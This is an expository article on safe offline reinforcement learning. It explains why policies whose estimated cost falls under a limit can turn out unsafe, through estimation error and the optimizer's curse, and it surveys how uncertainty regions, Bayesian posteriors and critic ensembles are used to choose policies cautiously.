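# Choosing safe policies in offline reinforcement learning when value estimates are wrong

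## Why can a policy with a safe estimated cost turn out unsafe?

In offline reinforcement learning, a program learns how to make a sequence of decisions from a fixed dataset of past decisions and their results. Unlike in ordinary reinforcement learning, it cannot try actions and adjust to what follows. *A Survey on Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Prudencio, Maximo and Colombini, 2022) names robotics, education, healthcare and autonomous driving as fields where such experimenting is expensive or dangerous. Simulators cannot always replace these experiments. *Offline Reinforcement Learning in Large State Spaces* (Jiang and Xie, 2025) points out that an accurate simulator is hard to build when patients, students or customers are part of the environment.

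Many of these applications have a safety requirement as well as a goal. For example, a delivery robot should be fast but rarely hit anything. Safe offline reinforcement learning looks for the policy with the highest expected reward among those whose expected cost stays under a limit, and it estimates both from the same fixed data. A policy's estimated cost can therefore be under the limit when its actual cost is over it. This happens more often than the size of the estimation errors alone would suggest, because searching for the policy with the best estimates tends to select one whose estimates are too optimistic. One family of methods responds by judging each policy against a range of possibilities instead of a single best guess.

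### Policies, values and the cost limit

The standard model is the Markov decision process. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, a probability $P(s' \mid s,a)$ of landing in state $s'$ after taking action $a$ in state $s$, a reward $r(s,a)$ for each step, a distribution over starting states, and a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and action, whatever route led there. A policy $\pi(a \mid s)$ gives the probability of each action in each state. Running it produces a trajectory of states, actions and rewards, and the return of that trajectory is

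$$r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

With $\gamma = 0.99$, a reward a hundred steps away is discounted to about 37% of its value. The goal is to maximise $J(\pi)$, the average return over all the trajectories the policy could produce.

A value function predicts this sum from a given point onwards. The state value $V^\pi(s)$ is the expected return from state $s$ under policy $\pi$, and the action value $Q^\pi(s,a)$ is the expected return after taking action $a$ first and following $\pi$ from then on. Researchers call the learned version of either one a critic. True action values satisfy the Bellman equation,

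$$Q^\pi(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\big[\, r(s,a) + \gamma\, Q^\pi(s',a') \,\big], \qquad a' \sim \pi(\cdot \mid s'),$$

which splits the value of an action into the immediate reward and the discounted value of whatever comes next. If the reward is 1 at every step and $\gamma = 0.9$, the value is 10, and indeed $10 = 1 + 0.9 \times 10$. The equation lets an algorithm learn long-run values from single recorded steps, by using its current estimate for the next state as part of the training target for this one. The name for this is bootstrapping.

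A constrained Markov decision process adds a cost $c$ for each step, say 1 for every collision and 0 otherwise, and with it a second pair of value functions that predict total future cost. Koirala, Jiang and colleagues (2024), in *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, state the resulting problem in its usual form:

$$\max_\pi\ V_r^\pi \quad \text{subject to} \quad V_c^\pi \le \kappa .$$

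Here $\kappa$ is the cost limit, and a policy violates the constraint if its expected total cost exceeds $\kappa$. Offline methods commonly also require the new policy to stay close to the behaviour policy, which is the policy that collected the data.

The limit applies to average cost, so a policy that has zero cost in nine runs out of ten and a cost of 100 in the tenth satisfies a limit of 10. In *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance*, Keswani, Kumar and colleagues (2026) look beyond expected cost partly because such a limit bounds violations in aggregate but does not address individual states.

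### Where the estimates go wrong

The simplest source of error is a small sample. The obvious way to evaluate a new policy from old data is importance sampling, which gives more weight to recorded trajectories that the new policy would have been likely to produce. Its estimates are unbiased, but the number of trajectories it needs can grow exponentially with their length. Jiang and Xie illustrate this with a process that has one state and two actions, where the behaviour policy chooses between the actions by coin toss at every step. If the new policy always takes the first action, only about one in a million recorded trajectories of 20 steps will match it, and importance sampling gives all the others zero weight. Yet the problem is easy, because a moderate number of single steps is enough to show what each action does.

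Value functions pool experience by state. In any large problem, an algorithm must fit them with a restricted family of functions, such as a neural network, which introduces approximation error. Jiang and Xie cite a classical result that fitted value estimation can diverge even with infinite data, perfect optimisation and a family that contains the true value function. The method solves a series of regressions, each with targets computed from the previous solution, so the family must also be able to represent every intermediate target. This stronger condition is called Bellman completeness. Enlarging the family does not reliably help, because adding functions can break the condition even if the smaller family met it.

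When the condition does hold, Jiang and Xie derive a bound for one standard estimator that puts the sources of error in a single formula. With probability at least $1-\delta$, and up to a constant factor,

$$\big|\hat J(\pi) - J(\pi)\big| \;\lesssim\; \frac{V_{\max}}{1-\gamma}\sqrt{\frac{C_\pi \,\log(|\mathcal F|/\delta)}{n}} .$$

Here $n$ is the sample size, $|\mathcal F|$ is the number of candidate functions, and $V_{\max}$ is the largest possible return. $C_\pi$ measures coverage, or how well the dataset represents what the policy would do. It is the largest ratio, over all state-action pairs, between how often the policy visits the pair and how often the pair occurs in the data. If a policy spends 10% of its time on a pair that makes up 0.1% of the data, $C_\pi$ is at least 100, and the bound is at least ten times looser than under perfect coverage. If the policy visits a pair that never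 occurs in the data, $C_\pi$ is infinite and the bound gives no guarantee. Two policies evaluated on the same million records can therefore have estimates of very different quality. The formula also holds for cost, since its derivation doesn't depend on whether the numbers measure something good or bad.

Actions absent from the data cause the most characteristic offline error. Q-learning, a standard family of algorithms, trains its critic towards the target

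$$y = r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s',a') .$$

The maximum runs over all actions, including ones that nobody took in state $s'$. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains that if the critic overestimates such an action, the maximum selects it and bootstrapping passes the error back to earlier states. Suppose every driver in a dataset braked at a certain point on the road, where braking is worth 5. Swerving there would cause a crash, but nobody in the dataset swerved, and the network extrapolates a value of 9 for it. The target one step earlier is then too high by about 4, and with $\gamma = 0.99$ an excess of about 2.4 remains fifty steps earlier. An online learner would swerve, crash and revise the estimate, but an offline learner never gets that correction.

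*Stabilizing Off-Policy Q-Learning via Bootstrapping Error Reduction* (2019) reports an extreme case of overestimation. Soft actor-critic, an online algorithm, was trained on fixed expert data for a simulated running robot. Its returns were negative, but its learned values became enormous and positive, and additional samples did not close the gap. According to *Safe Deployment of Offline Reinforcement Learning via Input Convex Action Correction* (2025), double Q-learning and target networks, which are commonly used to stabilise online learning, only slightly reduce the overestimation.

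For cost estimates, the dangerous error is an underestimate, the reverse of the problem with rewards. Keswani and colleagues describe how, with a critic that predicts future violations, minimising over the entire action space reaches actions outside the data and makes the hazard look smaller than it is. A network that wrongly assigns a high reward to a swerve absent from the data may just as easily rate that swerve as free of collisions.

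Errors also compound once the policy is running. The tutorial *Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2020) explains how this happens when a policy only imitates recorded actions. At each of $H$ steps, the policy has a small chance $\epsilon$ of entering a state unlike any in the data, where it may keep making mistakes until the last step. The upper bound on total mistakes therefore grows like $\epsilon H^2$, compared with $\epsilon H$ for a learner that can collect corrections online. For $\epsilon = 0.001$ and $H = 100$, these terms are 10 and 0.1. Imitation is a simpler task than improving on the data, but the same mechanism applies to any policy that leaves the states covered by the data.

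### The optimiser's curse

Even if every estimate were unbiased, too high as often as too low and by the same amounts, the option with the best estimate would still turn out worse than estimated on average. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this effect in *The Optimizer's Curse*, writing about business decisions in which analysts rank alternatives by estimated value and recommend the top one.

*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) reproduces their simplest example, in which three alternatives are all truly worth zero. Each estimate has an independent normal error with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so a decision maker who chooses it expects 0.85 on average but gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four alternatives and 1.54 with ten. Each estimate is unbiased on its own, so the bias comes entirely from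 selecting the highest one.

Ben-Haim's proof takes one line. Write $\hat v_i$ for the estimated value of option $i$ and $v_i$ for its true value, let $i^*$ be the option with the highest estimate, and let $i'$ be the option that is truly best. Then

$$\hat v_{i^*} - v_{i^*} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i^*} - v_{i'} \;\ge\; \hat v_{i'} - v_{i'} .$$

The first step holds because no true value exceeds $v_{i'}$, and the second holds because no estimate exceeds $\hat v_{i^*}$. When estimates are unbiased, the last expression has mean zero, so the average disappointment on the left cannot be negative.

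The optimizer's curse weakens when the options' true values lie far apart, because the best option then usually has the highest estimate. It weakens less quickly than the original article claimed, however. In their *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"*, Smith and Winkler (2007) traced some wrong figures to a fault in their simulation. For three options whose true values are one standard deviation apart, the average disappointment is 0.54, not the 0.22 first reported, even though the decision maker picks the right option 73% of the time. Shared errors also weaken the curse, because if all estimates are too high by the same amount, choosing among them adds no further overestimation.

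More data reduces the amount by which a chosen policy's true cost exceeds its estimate, but it does not make such excesses rare. In optimisation from samples generally, the probability that the chosen solution does worse than its estimate does not vanish as the sample grows. *Smoothed $f$-Divergence Distributionally Robust Optimization* (2023) connects this result to the optimiser's curse.

Buckman, Gelada and Bellemare (2020), in *The Importance of Pessimism in Fixed-Dataset Policy Optimization*, brought the idea to offline reinforcement learning. They bound the loss from choosing by an estimate $\hat f$ in place of the true objective $f$. With $x^*$ the truly best choice and $\hat x^*$ the one that looks best,

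$$f(x^*) - f(\hat x^*) \;\le\; \inf_x \big( [f(x^*) - f(x)] + [f(x) - \hat f(x)] \big) + \sup_x \big( \hat f(x) - f(x) \big) .$$

The first term is small if there is at least one good policy that the estimate doesn't badly underrate, but the second is small only if the estimate doesn't greatly overrate any policy. For example, suppose 99 of 100 policies are estimated perfectly and the remaining one is a poor policy. If its estimate is 30 too high, the algorithm may choose it and lose up to 30. If its estimate is 30 too low, the error does no harm because the algorithm won't choose that policy.

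There are also far more policies to choose from than a business has alternatives. Ten states with four actions each already allow over a million deterministic policies. Buckman and colleagues argue that in realistic tasks most policies are bad and most have very uncertain values, so an algorithm that ignores this uncertainty will probably overrate several bad policies and choose one of them. Their argument relies on a plausible description of real tasks rather than a theorem, but it explains why such naive algorithms can do badly even with practically unlimited data from a near-optimal policy. Those data give a precise estimate of that policy's value but leave the values of all the others uncertain.

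### The same curse under a cost limit

Suppose ten policies all have a true expected cost of 12, against a limit of 10, so all ten are unsafe. Each cost estimate is unbiased, with an independent normal error whose standard deviation is 3. A policy looks safe when its error is $-2$ or lower, which has a probability of about 25%. The chance that all ten estimates are above the limit is $0.75^{10}$, or roughly 5%. So with probability about 95%, at least one policy looks safe, and an algorithm that discards policies with estimates above the limit and picks the best of the rest will return an unsafe policy.

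If reward and cost errors are unrelated, the returned policy's estimated cost averages about 8.2, clearly below the limit. An especially cautious algorithm that ignored reward and chose the policy with the lowest estimated cost would return one with an average estimated cost of about 7.4 and a true cost of 12. Four times as much data would halve the standard deviation and cut each policy's chance of passing to 9%, but the chance that at least one of the ten passes would still be 62%.

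This example is harsher than practice because it assumes the errors are independent. Usually one critic scores all the candidates from one dataset, so their errors are partly correlated. If all ten policies shared a single error, the 95% would drop to 25%. The example also has no safe candidates, but adding some would prevent an unsafe choice only if one of them beat the unsafe policies on estimated reward. In problems where speed or risk increases reward, the unsafe policies tend to have higher rewards.

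Thind, Liang and colleagues (2026) measured the effect outside reinforcement learning in *Selected-Risk Calibration for Feasibility at Returned Decisions*. They studied optimisation problems where a learned model stands in for a constraint that only a simulator or an experiment can check, such as the minimum pressure in a water network. They added a safety margin using conformal prediction, a standard technique that uses held-out data to set a margin large enough for a chosen share of random new points. A margin that was large enough for about 90% of random inputs was large enough for as few as 17% of the decisions the optimiser returned.

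A small example of theirs shows how this can happen. Decisions are points $(u,v)$ in a unit square. The true constraint is $u + v \le 1$, but the learned one is $v \le 1$, so it underestimates the cost at each point by exactly $u$. The conformal margin lowers the permitted $v$ somewhat. Every objective favours a large $v$, so the optimiser chooses a point on the top edge of the permitted set. Some objectives also favour a large $u$, and for these it chooses the right-hand corner, where the learned constraint is most wrong and the true one is violated. The violation rate equals the share of objectives that favour a large $u$, which can be anything from none to all, whatever the coverage on random points.

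The 17% figure comes from choosing single decisions, so it is not a violation rate for reinforcement learning. But the same mechanism can operate wherever an objective pushes against a learned constraint, as it does in safe offline reinforcement learning. Small errors also matter more when there is a limit. If the limit is 10, a policy with an estimated cost just under 10 and a true cost just over it is unsafe, whereas a slightly overestimated reward only means the user gets slightly less reward than expected.

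### Three policies and a limit of 10

In this invented example, an algorithm chooses among three candidate policies with a cost limit of 10. It has the following estimates, each with its standard error.

| Policy | Estimated reward | Estimated cost |
|---|---|---|
| A | 60 ± 2 | 6 ± 1 |
| B | 75 ± 6 | 8 ± 1.5 |
| C | 90 ± 20 | 8 ± 6 |

Policy A stays close to the behavior recorded in the dataset, and Policy B departs from it moderately. Policy C relies on actions that are rare in the dataset, which is why its errors are wide. A point estimate is a single best guess used as if it were exact. Judged by these estimates, all three policies are safe and C is the best by 15.

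If each policy's true cost is roughly normally distributed around its estimate, with the standard error as the standard deviation, C has about a 37% chance of breaking the limit, B has about a 9% chance, and A has almost none. The normal distribution is a crude approximation for C, since costs cannot be negative. C is still more likely than not to earn more than B, so a user indifferent to safety might reasonably choose it. B and C have the same estimated cost, so an algorithm that uses only estimated costs cannot distinguish between them.

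Smith and Winkler recommend starting from a prior belief about how good such options usually are and pulling each estimate towards it, the noisier ones further. Suppose experience suggests rewards of 70 ± 10 for policies of this kind. C's estimated reward then falls to 74.0 and B's to 73.7, cutting C's lead from 15 to 0.3. With a prior of 12 ± 4 for cost, C's estimated cost rises to 10.8, over the limit, while B's rises only to 8.5. But a cost prior centred on 8 would leave C's estimate at 8, within the limit. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian approach because it is unclear where these priors should come from.

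### Two meanings of "region"

Some methods optimise against a region instead of relying on a single estimate for each policy, but the literature uses "region" for two different things. One is an uncertainty region, which is the set of values, value functions or models of the environment that the data do not rule out at a chosen confidence level. For policy C, every expected cost from 0 to 20 lies within two standard errors of the estimate, so a method that guards against the whole range would have to treat C as possibly unsafe. This kind of region reflects uncertainty due to limited data, so more data should shrink it.

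The feasible region is the set of states from which some policy can avoid every future violation. A train moving at full speed ten metres from the buffers has not hit anything yet, but it is already outside the feasible region because it cannot brake in time. The environment determines the boundary of this region, so more data can help an algorithm locate the boundary but cannot change it.

An offline algorithm must estimate the feasible region from the same fixed data. Keswani and colleagues train two critics to predict the worst future violation and use the higher prediction to reduce the effect of approximation error. A state can still pass their test while lying outside the true feasible region.

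## What is an uncertainty region and how is it built from fixed data?

An uncertainty region is a set that an algorithm computes from the dataset so that it contains the true value, value function or model with a chosen probability, usually written $1-\delta$. In this section, "region" never means a set of states. If $\delta = 0.05$ and we collected many datasets in the same way and computed a region from each, at least 95% of the regions would contain the truth. A region that included every possible value would always contain the truth but would be useless, so the aim is to make the region as small as possible while keeping the chosen probability.

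### An interval for each state and action

The simplest region is an interval around an average. Suppose the dataset has $n$ independent outcomes of one action in one state, each between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, which Jiang and Xie describe as the foundation of supervised learning, bounds the distance between their average $\bar x$ and the true mean $\mu$. With probability at least $1-\delta$,

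$$|\bar x - \mu| \;\le\; \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}} .$$

If an action led to a collision in 2 of 50 recorded cases, its estimated collision probability is 0.04. For $\delta = 0.05$, the bound is 0.19, so the interval runs from 0 to 0.23. Reducing the bound to 0.01 would take more than 18,000 records. The inequality uses only the range of the outcomes and ignores their variance, so it gives wider intervals than necessary for rare events such as collisions.

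A policy visits many states, so the intervals for all of them should hold at once. With 1,000 state-action pairs, it is enough to give each interval a failure probability of $\delta/1000$, because the chance that at least one fails is at most the sum of the separate chances. For 50 records, the bound then grows from 0.19 to 0.33. Li, Ma and Srebro (2022), in *Pessimism for Offline Linear Contextual Bandits using ℓp Confidence Sets*, write the lower end of such an interval for rewards as

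$$\hat r(s,a) - c\,\sqrt{\frac{\log(SA/\delta)}{n(s,a)}},$$

where $S$ and $A$ are the numbers of states and actions, $n(s,a)$ counts the records of the pair, and $c$ is a constant. A cautious estimate of cost uses the upper end, with a plus sign.

For a pair without records, the interval is the full range of possible outcomes. The formula also covers only the immediate outcome of an action. Because of bootstrapping, a critic's targets for long-run value are not independent draws around the true value. One can carry the uncertainty through every later step, but this makes the intervals much wider. Krishnamurthy et al. (2025), in *Selective Uncertainty Propagation in Offline RL*, observe that many real problems lie between the one-step case and the hardest multi-step case. Their intervals adapt to the difficulty of the distribution shift, and they show benefits in toy environments.

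### Ellipsoids and other sets for linear values

In large problems most pairs have no records, so a region must use information from similar pairs. Li and colleagues study one-step decisions in which the expected reward is linear, $r(s,a) = \phi(s,a)^\top\theta^*$. Here $\phi$ is a known list of $d$ features and $\theta^*$ an unknown list of weights. Least squares gives an estimate $\hat\theta$, and the region around it is

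$$\Theta_p = \Big\{\theta : \big\|\Sigma^{1/2}(\theta - \hat\theta)\big\|_p \le \rho_p\Big\}, \qquad \rho_p = d^{1/p}\sqrt{\frac{2\log(d/\delta)}{n}} .$$

The matrix $\Sigma$ is the average of $\phi\phi^\top$ over the data. The $\ell_p$ norm $\|v\|_p = (\sum_i |v_i|^p)^{1/p}$ determines the shape. For $p=2$ it is ordinary length and the set is an ellipsoid, while for $p=\infty$ it is the largest coordinate and the set is a box in rescaled coordinates. For a policy with average features $\bar\phi$, the lowest value in the region lies below the estimate by

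$$\rho_p\,\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\bar\phi\big\|_q, \qquad \tfrac1p + \tfrac1q = 1 .$$

The factor $\Sigma^{-1/2}$ makes this gap large for features that are rare in the data. If each record has exactly one of two features, the first in 99% of records and the second in 1%, the gap is about ten times larger for a policy that relies on the second feature than for one that relies on the first.

With these radii, the $p=\infty$ set lies inside all the others, and Li and colleagues find that its performance bound is the best of the family, up to logarithmic factors. If every state-action pair has its own feature, this set reduces to the separate intervals of the tabular case.

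The construction assumes that the features are known, that rewards are linear in them, and that the noise has tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. In the survey *PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning*, Steier (2025) warns that applying linear bounds to the features of an arbitrary deep network breaks the linearity assumption and can produce misleading confidence. More data does not fix this, because the region shrinks around the wrong answer.

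### Value functions with a small Bellman error

For long-run values, the Bellman equation offers a test of whether a candidate value function fits the data. Jiang and Xie write the loss as

$$\mathcal L(g; f, \pi) = \text{average over the data of } \big(g(s,a) - r - \gamma f(s',\pi)\big)^2,$$

where $f(s',\pi)$ is the value that $f$ gives to the next state under policy $\pi$. Setting $g = f$ measures how well $f$ predicts its own targets, but the result also includes randomness that no function can predict. Suppose a reward is 0 or 1 with equal probability and the episode then ends. The true value of 0.5 has an expected squared error of 0.25, and a wrong value of 0.6 has 0.26. The region therefore uses the excess over the best possible fit:

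$$\mathcal F_\varepsilon(\pi) = \Big\{ f \in \mathcal F : \mathcal L(f;f,\pi) - \min_{g\in\mathcal F}\mathcal L(g;f,\pi) \le \varepsilon \Big\}.$$

In the example, the excess is 0 for the true value and 0.01 for the wrong one. This set is the basis of Bellman-consistent pessimism, which Xie and colleagues proposed in 2021. Li and colleagues show that this set is exactly the ellipsoid with $p=2$ in the one-step linear problem.

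If the family $\mathcal F$ contains the true value function, that function passes the test for a suitable $\varepsilon$ because, apart from sampling error, no other function predicts its targets better. Excluding false functions is harder because it requires Bellman completeness, without which $\mathcal F$ may lack the function $g$ that would reveal the error in $f$. Steier notes that this condition can rarely be checked in practice.

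The test also applies only to state-action pairs in the data. *Universal Value-Function Uncertainties* (Zanger, Weltevrede and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a chain of states in which the recorded policy always takes action $a$, but the policy under evaluation takes action $b$ in the third state. The data contain no record of what $b$ is worth there, so functions that disagree widely about it can all have zero Bellman error. With the paper's discount factor of 0.7, if $b$ could be worth anything from 0 to 10, the value one step earlier could vary by 7 and the value two steps earlier by 4.9. The region correctly includes all these functions, whereas training a single critic returns one of them and gives no sign that the others fit equally well.

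*Bellman Calibration for V-Learning in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) offers a weaker property that does not require completeness. After training, a correction step adjusts the predictions to match the Bellman targets on average across states with similar predicted values. Predictions for individual states can still be far off, so the correction does not give an uncertainty region for any particular state.

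### Models close to the estimated one

A region can also consist of models of the environment. The natural estimate $\hat P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the share of records of the pair $(s,a)$ that led to $s'$. With $S$ possible next states and $n$ independent records, a standard inequality places the true distribution, with probability at least $1-\delta$, in the set

$$\Big\{P : \sum_{s'} \big|P(s'\mid s,a) - \hat P(s'\mid s,a)\big| \le \sqrt{\tfrac{2\ln(2^S/\delta)}{n}}\Big\}.$$

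For 10 next states, 100 records and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is 0.45. A model in the set can shift up to half of that, about 0.22, in probability from other next states to the worst one. If 2% of the records led to a crash, the set includes models with a crash probability of 24%. The bound grows with the number of states, so it is useless when states are camera images.

*MOPO* (Yu, Thomas and colleagues, 2020) shows how such model errors affect the return. Suppose $u(s,a)$ is at least as large as the distance between the learned and true next-state distributions, as measured by the sum above. If an algorithm replaces the reward with $r(s,a) - \lambda u(s,a)$, a policy's penalized return in the learned model cannot exceed its true return. For rewards between $-1$ and 1, the required factor is $\lambda = \gamma/(1-\gamma)$, which is 99 when $\gamma = 0.99$. A model error of only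 0.1 then lowers the reward by 9.9 per step, nearly ten times the largest possible reward. A tighter version assumes that values change smoothly from state to state, which Yu and colleagues say is generally impossible to verify in this setting.

MOPO's guarantee takes $u$ as given. Its experiments replace $u$ with a heuristic, the variance that learned models predict, so the guarantee no longer applies. *SUMO* (Qiao, Lyu and colleagues, 2025) instead proposes a search-based estimate of model uncertainty and reports that it improves MOPO and other methods on standard datasets.

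### Posteriors over models

A Bayesian method starts with a prior distribution over models and updates it with the data. Each model implies a value for a policy, so the resulting posterior over models also gives a distribution over values. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, show how to compute its variance $U^\pi$ recursively, much as the Bellman equation gives the values themselves:

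$$U^\pi(s) = \gamma^2\,\Big( u(s) + \mathbb E\big[\,U^\pi(s')\,\big] \Big), \qquad a \sim \pi(\cdot\mid s),\quad s' \sim \bar p(\cdot\mid s,a) .$$

Here $\bar p$ is the average model under the posterior. The local term $u(s)$ is the variance of the next state's value under $\bar p$, minus the average variance within each model. The subtraction separates epistemic uncertainty, which comes from limited data, from aleatoric uncertainty, which is randomness that remains with any amount of data.

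Suppose an action leads to a state worth 100 if it succeeds and 0 if it fails, and the data contain 8 successes and 2 failures. With a uniform prior on the success probability and no discounting, the value averages 75. The outcome has a variance of 1,875 under the average model and an average variance of 1,731 within single models. The difference, 144, is the variance of the value across models, so the value has a standard deviation of 12. With 80 successes and 20 failures, that standard deviation falls to 4, although the outcome of a single attempt is almost as random as before. The heuristic in MOPO is therefore an odd choice, since Luis and colleagues describe it as an aleatoric standard deviation, which measures the randomness of outcomes rather than uncertainty about the model.

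Earlier versions of the recursion gave only an upper bound on the variance. The new one is exact if no state occurs twice in an episode and the posterior treats the transitions of different state-action pairs as independent. Adding the step number to the state satisfies the first condition. Neural networks violate the second because they share weights between pairs, so Luis and colleagues use an approximation for them.

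An interval of two standard deviations either side of the posterior mean contains about 95% of the posterior probability if the posterior is roughly normal. That 95% is a degree of belief that depends on the prior. If the prior gives crashes far too low a probability and there is little data, such intervals will contain the true value less than 95% of the time.

### Separate intervals and joint sets

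Pointwise regions give every state and action its own interval, so all the values can be at their worst ends at once. A joint region is a set of whole functions, and it leaves out combinations that conflict with the data. Suppose two states have values $\theta$ and $-\theta$, and the data show only that $\theta$ lies between $-5$ and 5. The joint region is then one diagonal of the square formed by the two intervals, and a policy that starts in each state half the time has a value of exactly 0. The pointwise region is the whole square, which includes the pair $(-5, -5)$, so it gives the same policy a lowest value of $-5$.

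Li and colleagues express the same point as an inequality for ellipsoids:

$$\big\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\,\mathbb E[\phi]\big\|_2 \;\le\; \mathbb E\big[\|\Sigma^{-1/2}\phi\|_2\big] .$$

The left side is proportional to the joint uncertainty about a policy's average value, and the right side is proportional to the average of the uncertainties about its value in individual states. The original guarantee for Bellman-consistent pessimism used the right side, and Li and colleagues tightened it by using the left side instead.

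Even without such links between states, a box can be too cautious. Suppose a policy spends equal time in 100 states whose value estimates have independent normal errors with standard deviation 1. For all 100 intervals to contain the true values with 95% probability, each must extend 3.5 on either side of its estimate, so the box allows an error of 3.5 in the policy's value. A 95% ellipsoid for all the errors together has a radius of about 11 and allows an error of only 1.1. But for a policy that stays in one state, the ellipsoid allows an error of 11, while the box still allows 3.5. The ellipsoid's advantage also depends on knowing the error distribution. The more general radius in the formula for $\Theta_2$ would be about 39 here, which allows larger errors than the box for both policies.

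Finding the worst member of a joint region usually takes more computation than applying a pointwise rule, which is one reason deep methods often use the latter.

### Ensembles, twin critics and penalties

Deep methods seldom compute any of the sets described so far. They commonly train $M$ critics on the same data from different random starting weights, and use the spread of their predictions as a measure of uncertainty:

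$$H(s,a) = \sqrt{\frac1M \sum_{m=1}^M \big(Q_m(s,a) - \bar Q(s,a)\big)^2} .$$

*Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains the Bayesian interpretation, in which the critics act as approximate draws from a posterior. Their value estimates should therefore be similar where data are plentiful and differ where data are scarce. Training many separate networks takes a lot of compute.

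Other methods use the lowest estimate from several reward critics. If the critics had independent, unbiased, normal errors, the lowest of two estimates would average 0.56 standard deviations below the true value, and the lowest of ten would average 1.54 below. Taking the minimum biases the estimate downward, the reverse of the optimizer's curse. The lowest estimate is too high only if every critic overestimates, which has a probability of 1/4 with two critics and about 1/1,000 with ten. For costs, the cautious choice is the highest estimate, as with the paired hazard critics of Keswani and colleagues.

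Real critics are far from independent, because they learn from the same data and often the same targets. If ten critics all underestimate the cost of a swerve by about 5, their highest estimate is still too low by about that much.

*Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Chenreddy and Delage, 2026) proves that taking the minimum separately for each action is equivalent to using a box around the critics' predictions. Suppose one critic values two actions at 10 and 2, and another values them at 2 and 10. Both critics value a policy that mixes the actions equally at 6, but its lowest value in the box is 2. The paper replaces the box with the convex hull of the predictions, which contains all their weighted averages, or with an ellipsoid around 90% of them. These were tested on RiverSwim, a small problem, with scores scaled so that the best policy gets 100. With an average of ten records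 per state, the box scored 47, the hull 58 and the ellipsoid 60. With a thousand records per state, all three scored 99 or 100.

The 90% is the share of critics inside the ellipsoid, not the probability that the true values are inside. Chenreddy and Delage leave finite-sample guarantees to future work. They also warn that the training loss alone may let the distribution of critics collapse to a single function. The region would then shrink to a point however little data there was, so training needs a safeguard such as early stopping.

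Penalties on unfamiliar actions are a third approach. Conservative Q-learning (CQL), for example, lowers the critic's values for actions outside the data and raises them for recorded ones. A cost critic would need the opposite adjustment. Another method, random network distillation, trains a network to copy a fixed random network on the recorded pairs and treats a large copying error elsewhere as a sign of unfamiliarity. This ignores uncertainty about later states. Zanger and colleagues correct for that by training the copy through bootstrapping on an artificial reward,

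$$r_h = h(s,a) - \gamma\, h(s',a'),$$

whose true value function is the fixed network $h$ itself. Since the right answer is known, they can measure the copy's error directly, and it includes the effect of data missing further along. For infinitely wide networks, this error equals the variance of an ensemble. That makes it a cheaper substitute for an ensemble, but does not establish that either one matches the error in the actual value function.

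*Beyond Penalization* (2026) uses disagreement among five models of the environment to decide whether to trust a prediction about an unfamiliar action. It treats the action as harmful if the variance of the models' predictions exceeds the 99th percentile of the variances on the dataset. This test filtered out fewer than 5% of actions, and the paper acknowledges that five models may be too few to capture the uncertainty.

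None of these practical measures guarantees that the true value lies within a stated range with a stated probability. The Hoeffding intervals, $\ell_p$ sets and count-based model sets give this guarantee if their assumptions hold, as do Bellman-error sets with a suitable $\varepsilon$. For posteriors, the stated probability is relative to the prior.

### Does disagreement between critics match their error?

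Without a guarantee, someone has to choose how strongly to penalise the spread. Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Uncertainty Estimation for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, adjust the penalty during training. For recorded pairs, each critic learns towards the target

$$r + \gamma\,\mathbb E\big[\bar Q(s',a') - \beta H(s',a')\big],$$

and for actions that the current policy suggests in recorded states, the target is $Q(s,a) - \omega H(s,a)$. Before applying the second target, the method estimates how common the suggested actions are in the data and removes the most common ones, so that the penalty falls on unfamiliar actions. It learns $\beta$ and $\omega$ by minimising each weight multiplied by the average absolute gap between target and estimate.

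For non-negative weights, that loss reaches its minimum of zero when the weight is zero, which removes the penalty. The amount of caution left after training therefore probably depends on the starting weights and the speed of learning, and it does not correspond to any confidence level. In a test on one dataset, different starting values of $\omega$ changed the results, while values of $\beta$ from 0.0001 to 0.1 made little difference.

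The method nevertheless earned high rewards. On 15 datasets of simulated robot movement from D4RL, a standard offline benchmark, it averaged 84.5, compared with 78.8 for the best of six alternatives. A score of 0 matches random behaviour and 100 matches an expert. These tasks have no cost limit, so the results don't measure constraint violations.

Wang and colleagues also checked the accuracy of the learned values. They trained soft actor-critic online on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, and treated its critic's predictions for 100 samples as the truth. Their method's values were closer to these predictions than the values from two rival methods were. But the predictions are also learned estimates, and they describe a different policy. Running each learned policy from the same states and averaging its returns would have measured the error directly. The test compares only values, so it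 does not show whether $H$ is large where the error is large.

In *UNIQ*, Upadhyay (2026) uses conformal prediction to try to put the ensemble's spread on a meaningful scale. On held-out records, the method measures the gap between each state's value and the reward plus the discounted value of the next state. It then divides the spread by a high quantile of these gaps and applies more caution in states where the result is large. Without this step, the score on one Hopper dataset fell from 59.3 to 16.1 in a single run. Upadhyay describes the step as a global rescaling, not a guarantee for each state. The gaps also measure one-step consistency on recorded data, which can be perfect while long-run values are badly wrong, as in the chain example of Zanger and colleagues.

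Ensembles can also be overconfident where caution matters. *Evaluation-Time Policy Switching for Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2025) reports that, with narrow expert data on Hopper, the spread of the critics' estimates was a poor guide to uncertainty outside the data. Encouraging the critics to differ can help, but it reduces performance on other datasets and requires more computation.

*CARE-VI* (2026), which concerns learning from stored experience more generally, notes that disagreement between critics reflects only the difference between their errors, so two critics that are both 5 too low show no disagreement. The method therefore sets a minimum uncertainty that applies even when the critics agree. Its error model passed all 12 checks on tail probabilities and all 260 on moments (averages of powers of the error), including in a setting with shared errors. These checks used controlled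 Gaussian errors, which are a much easier test than the errors of critics trained on a fixed dataset.

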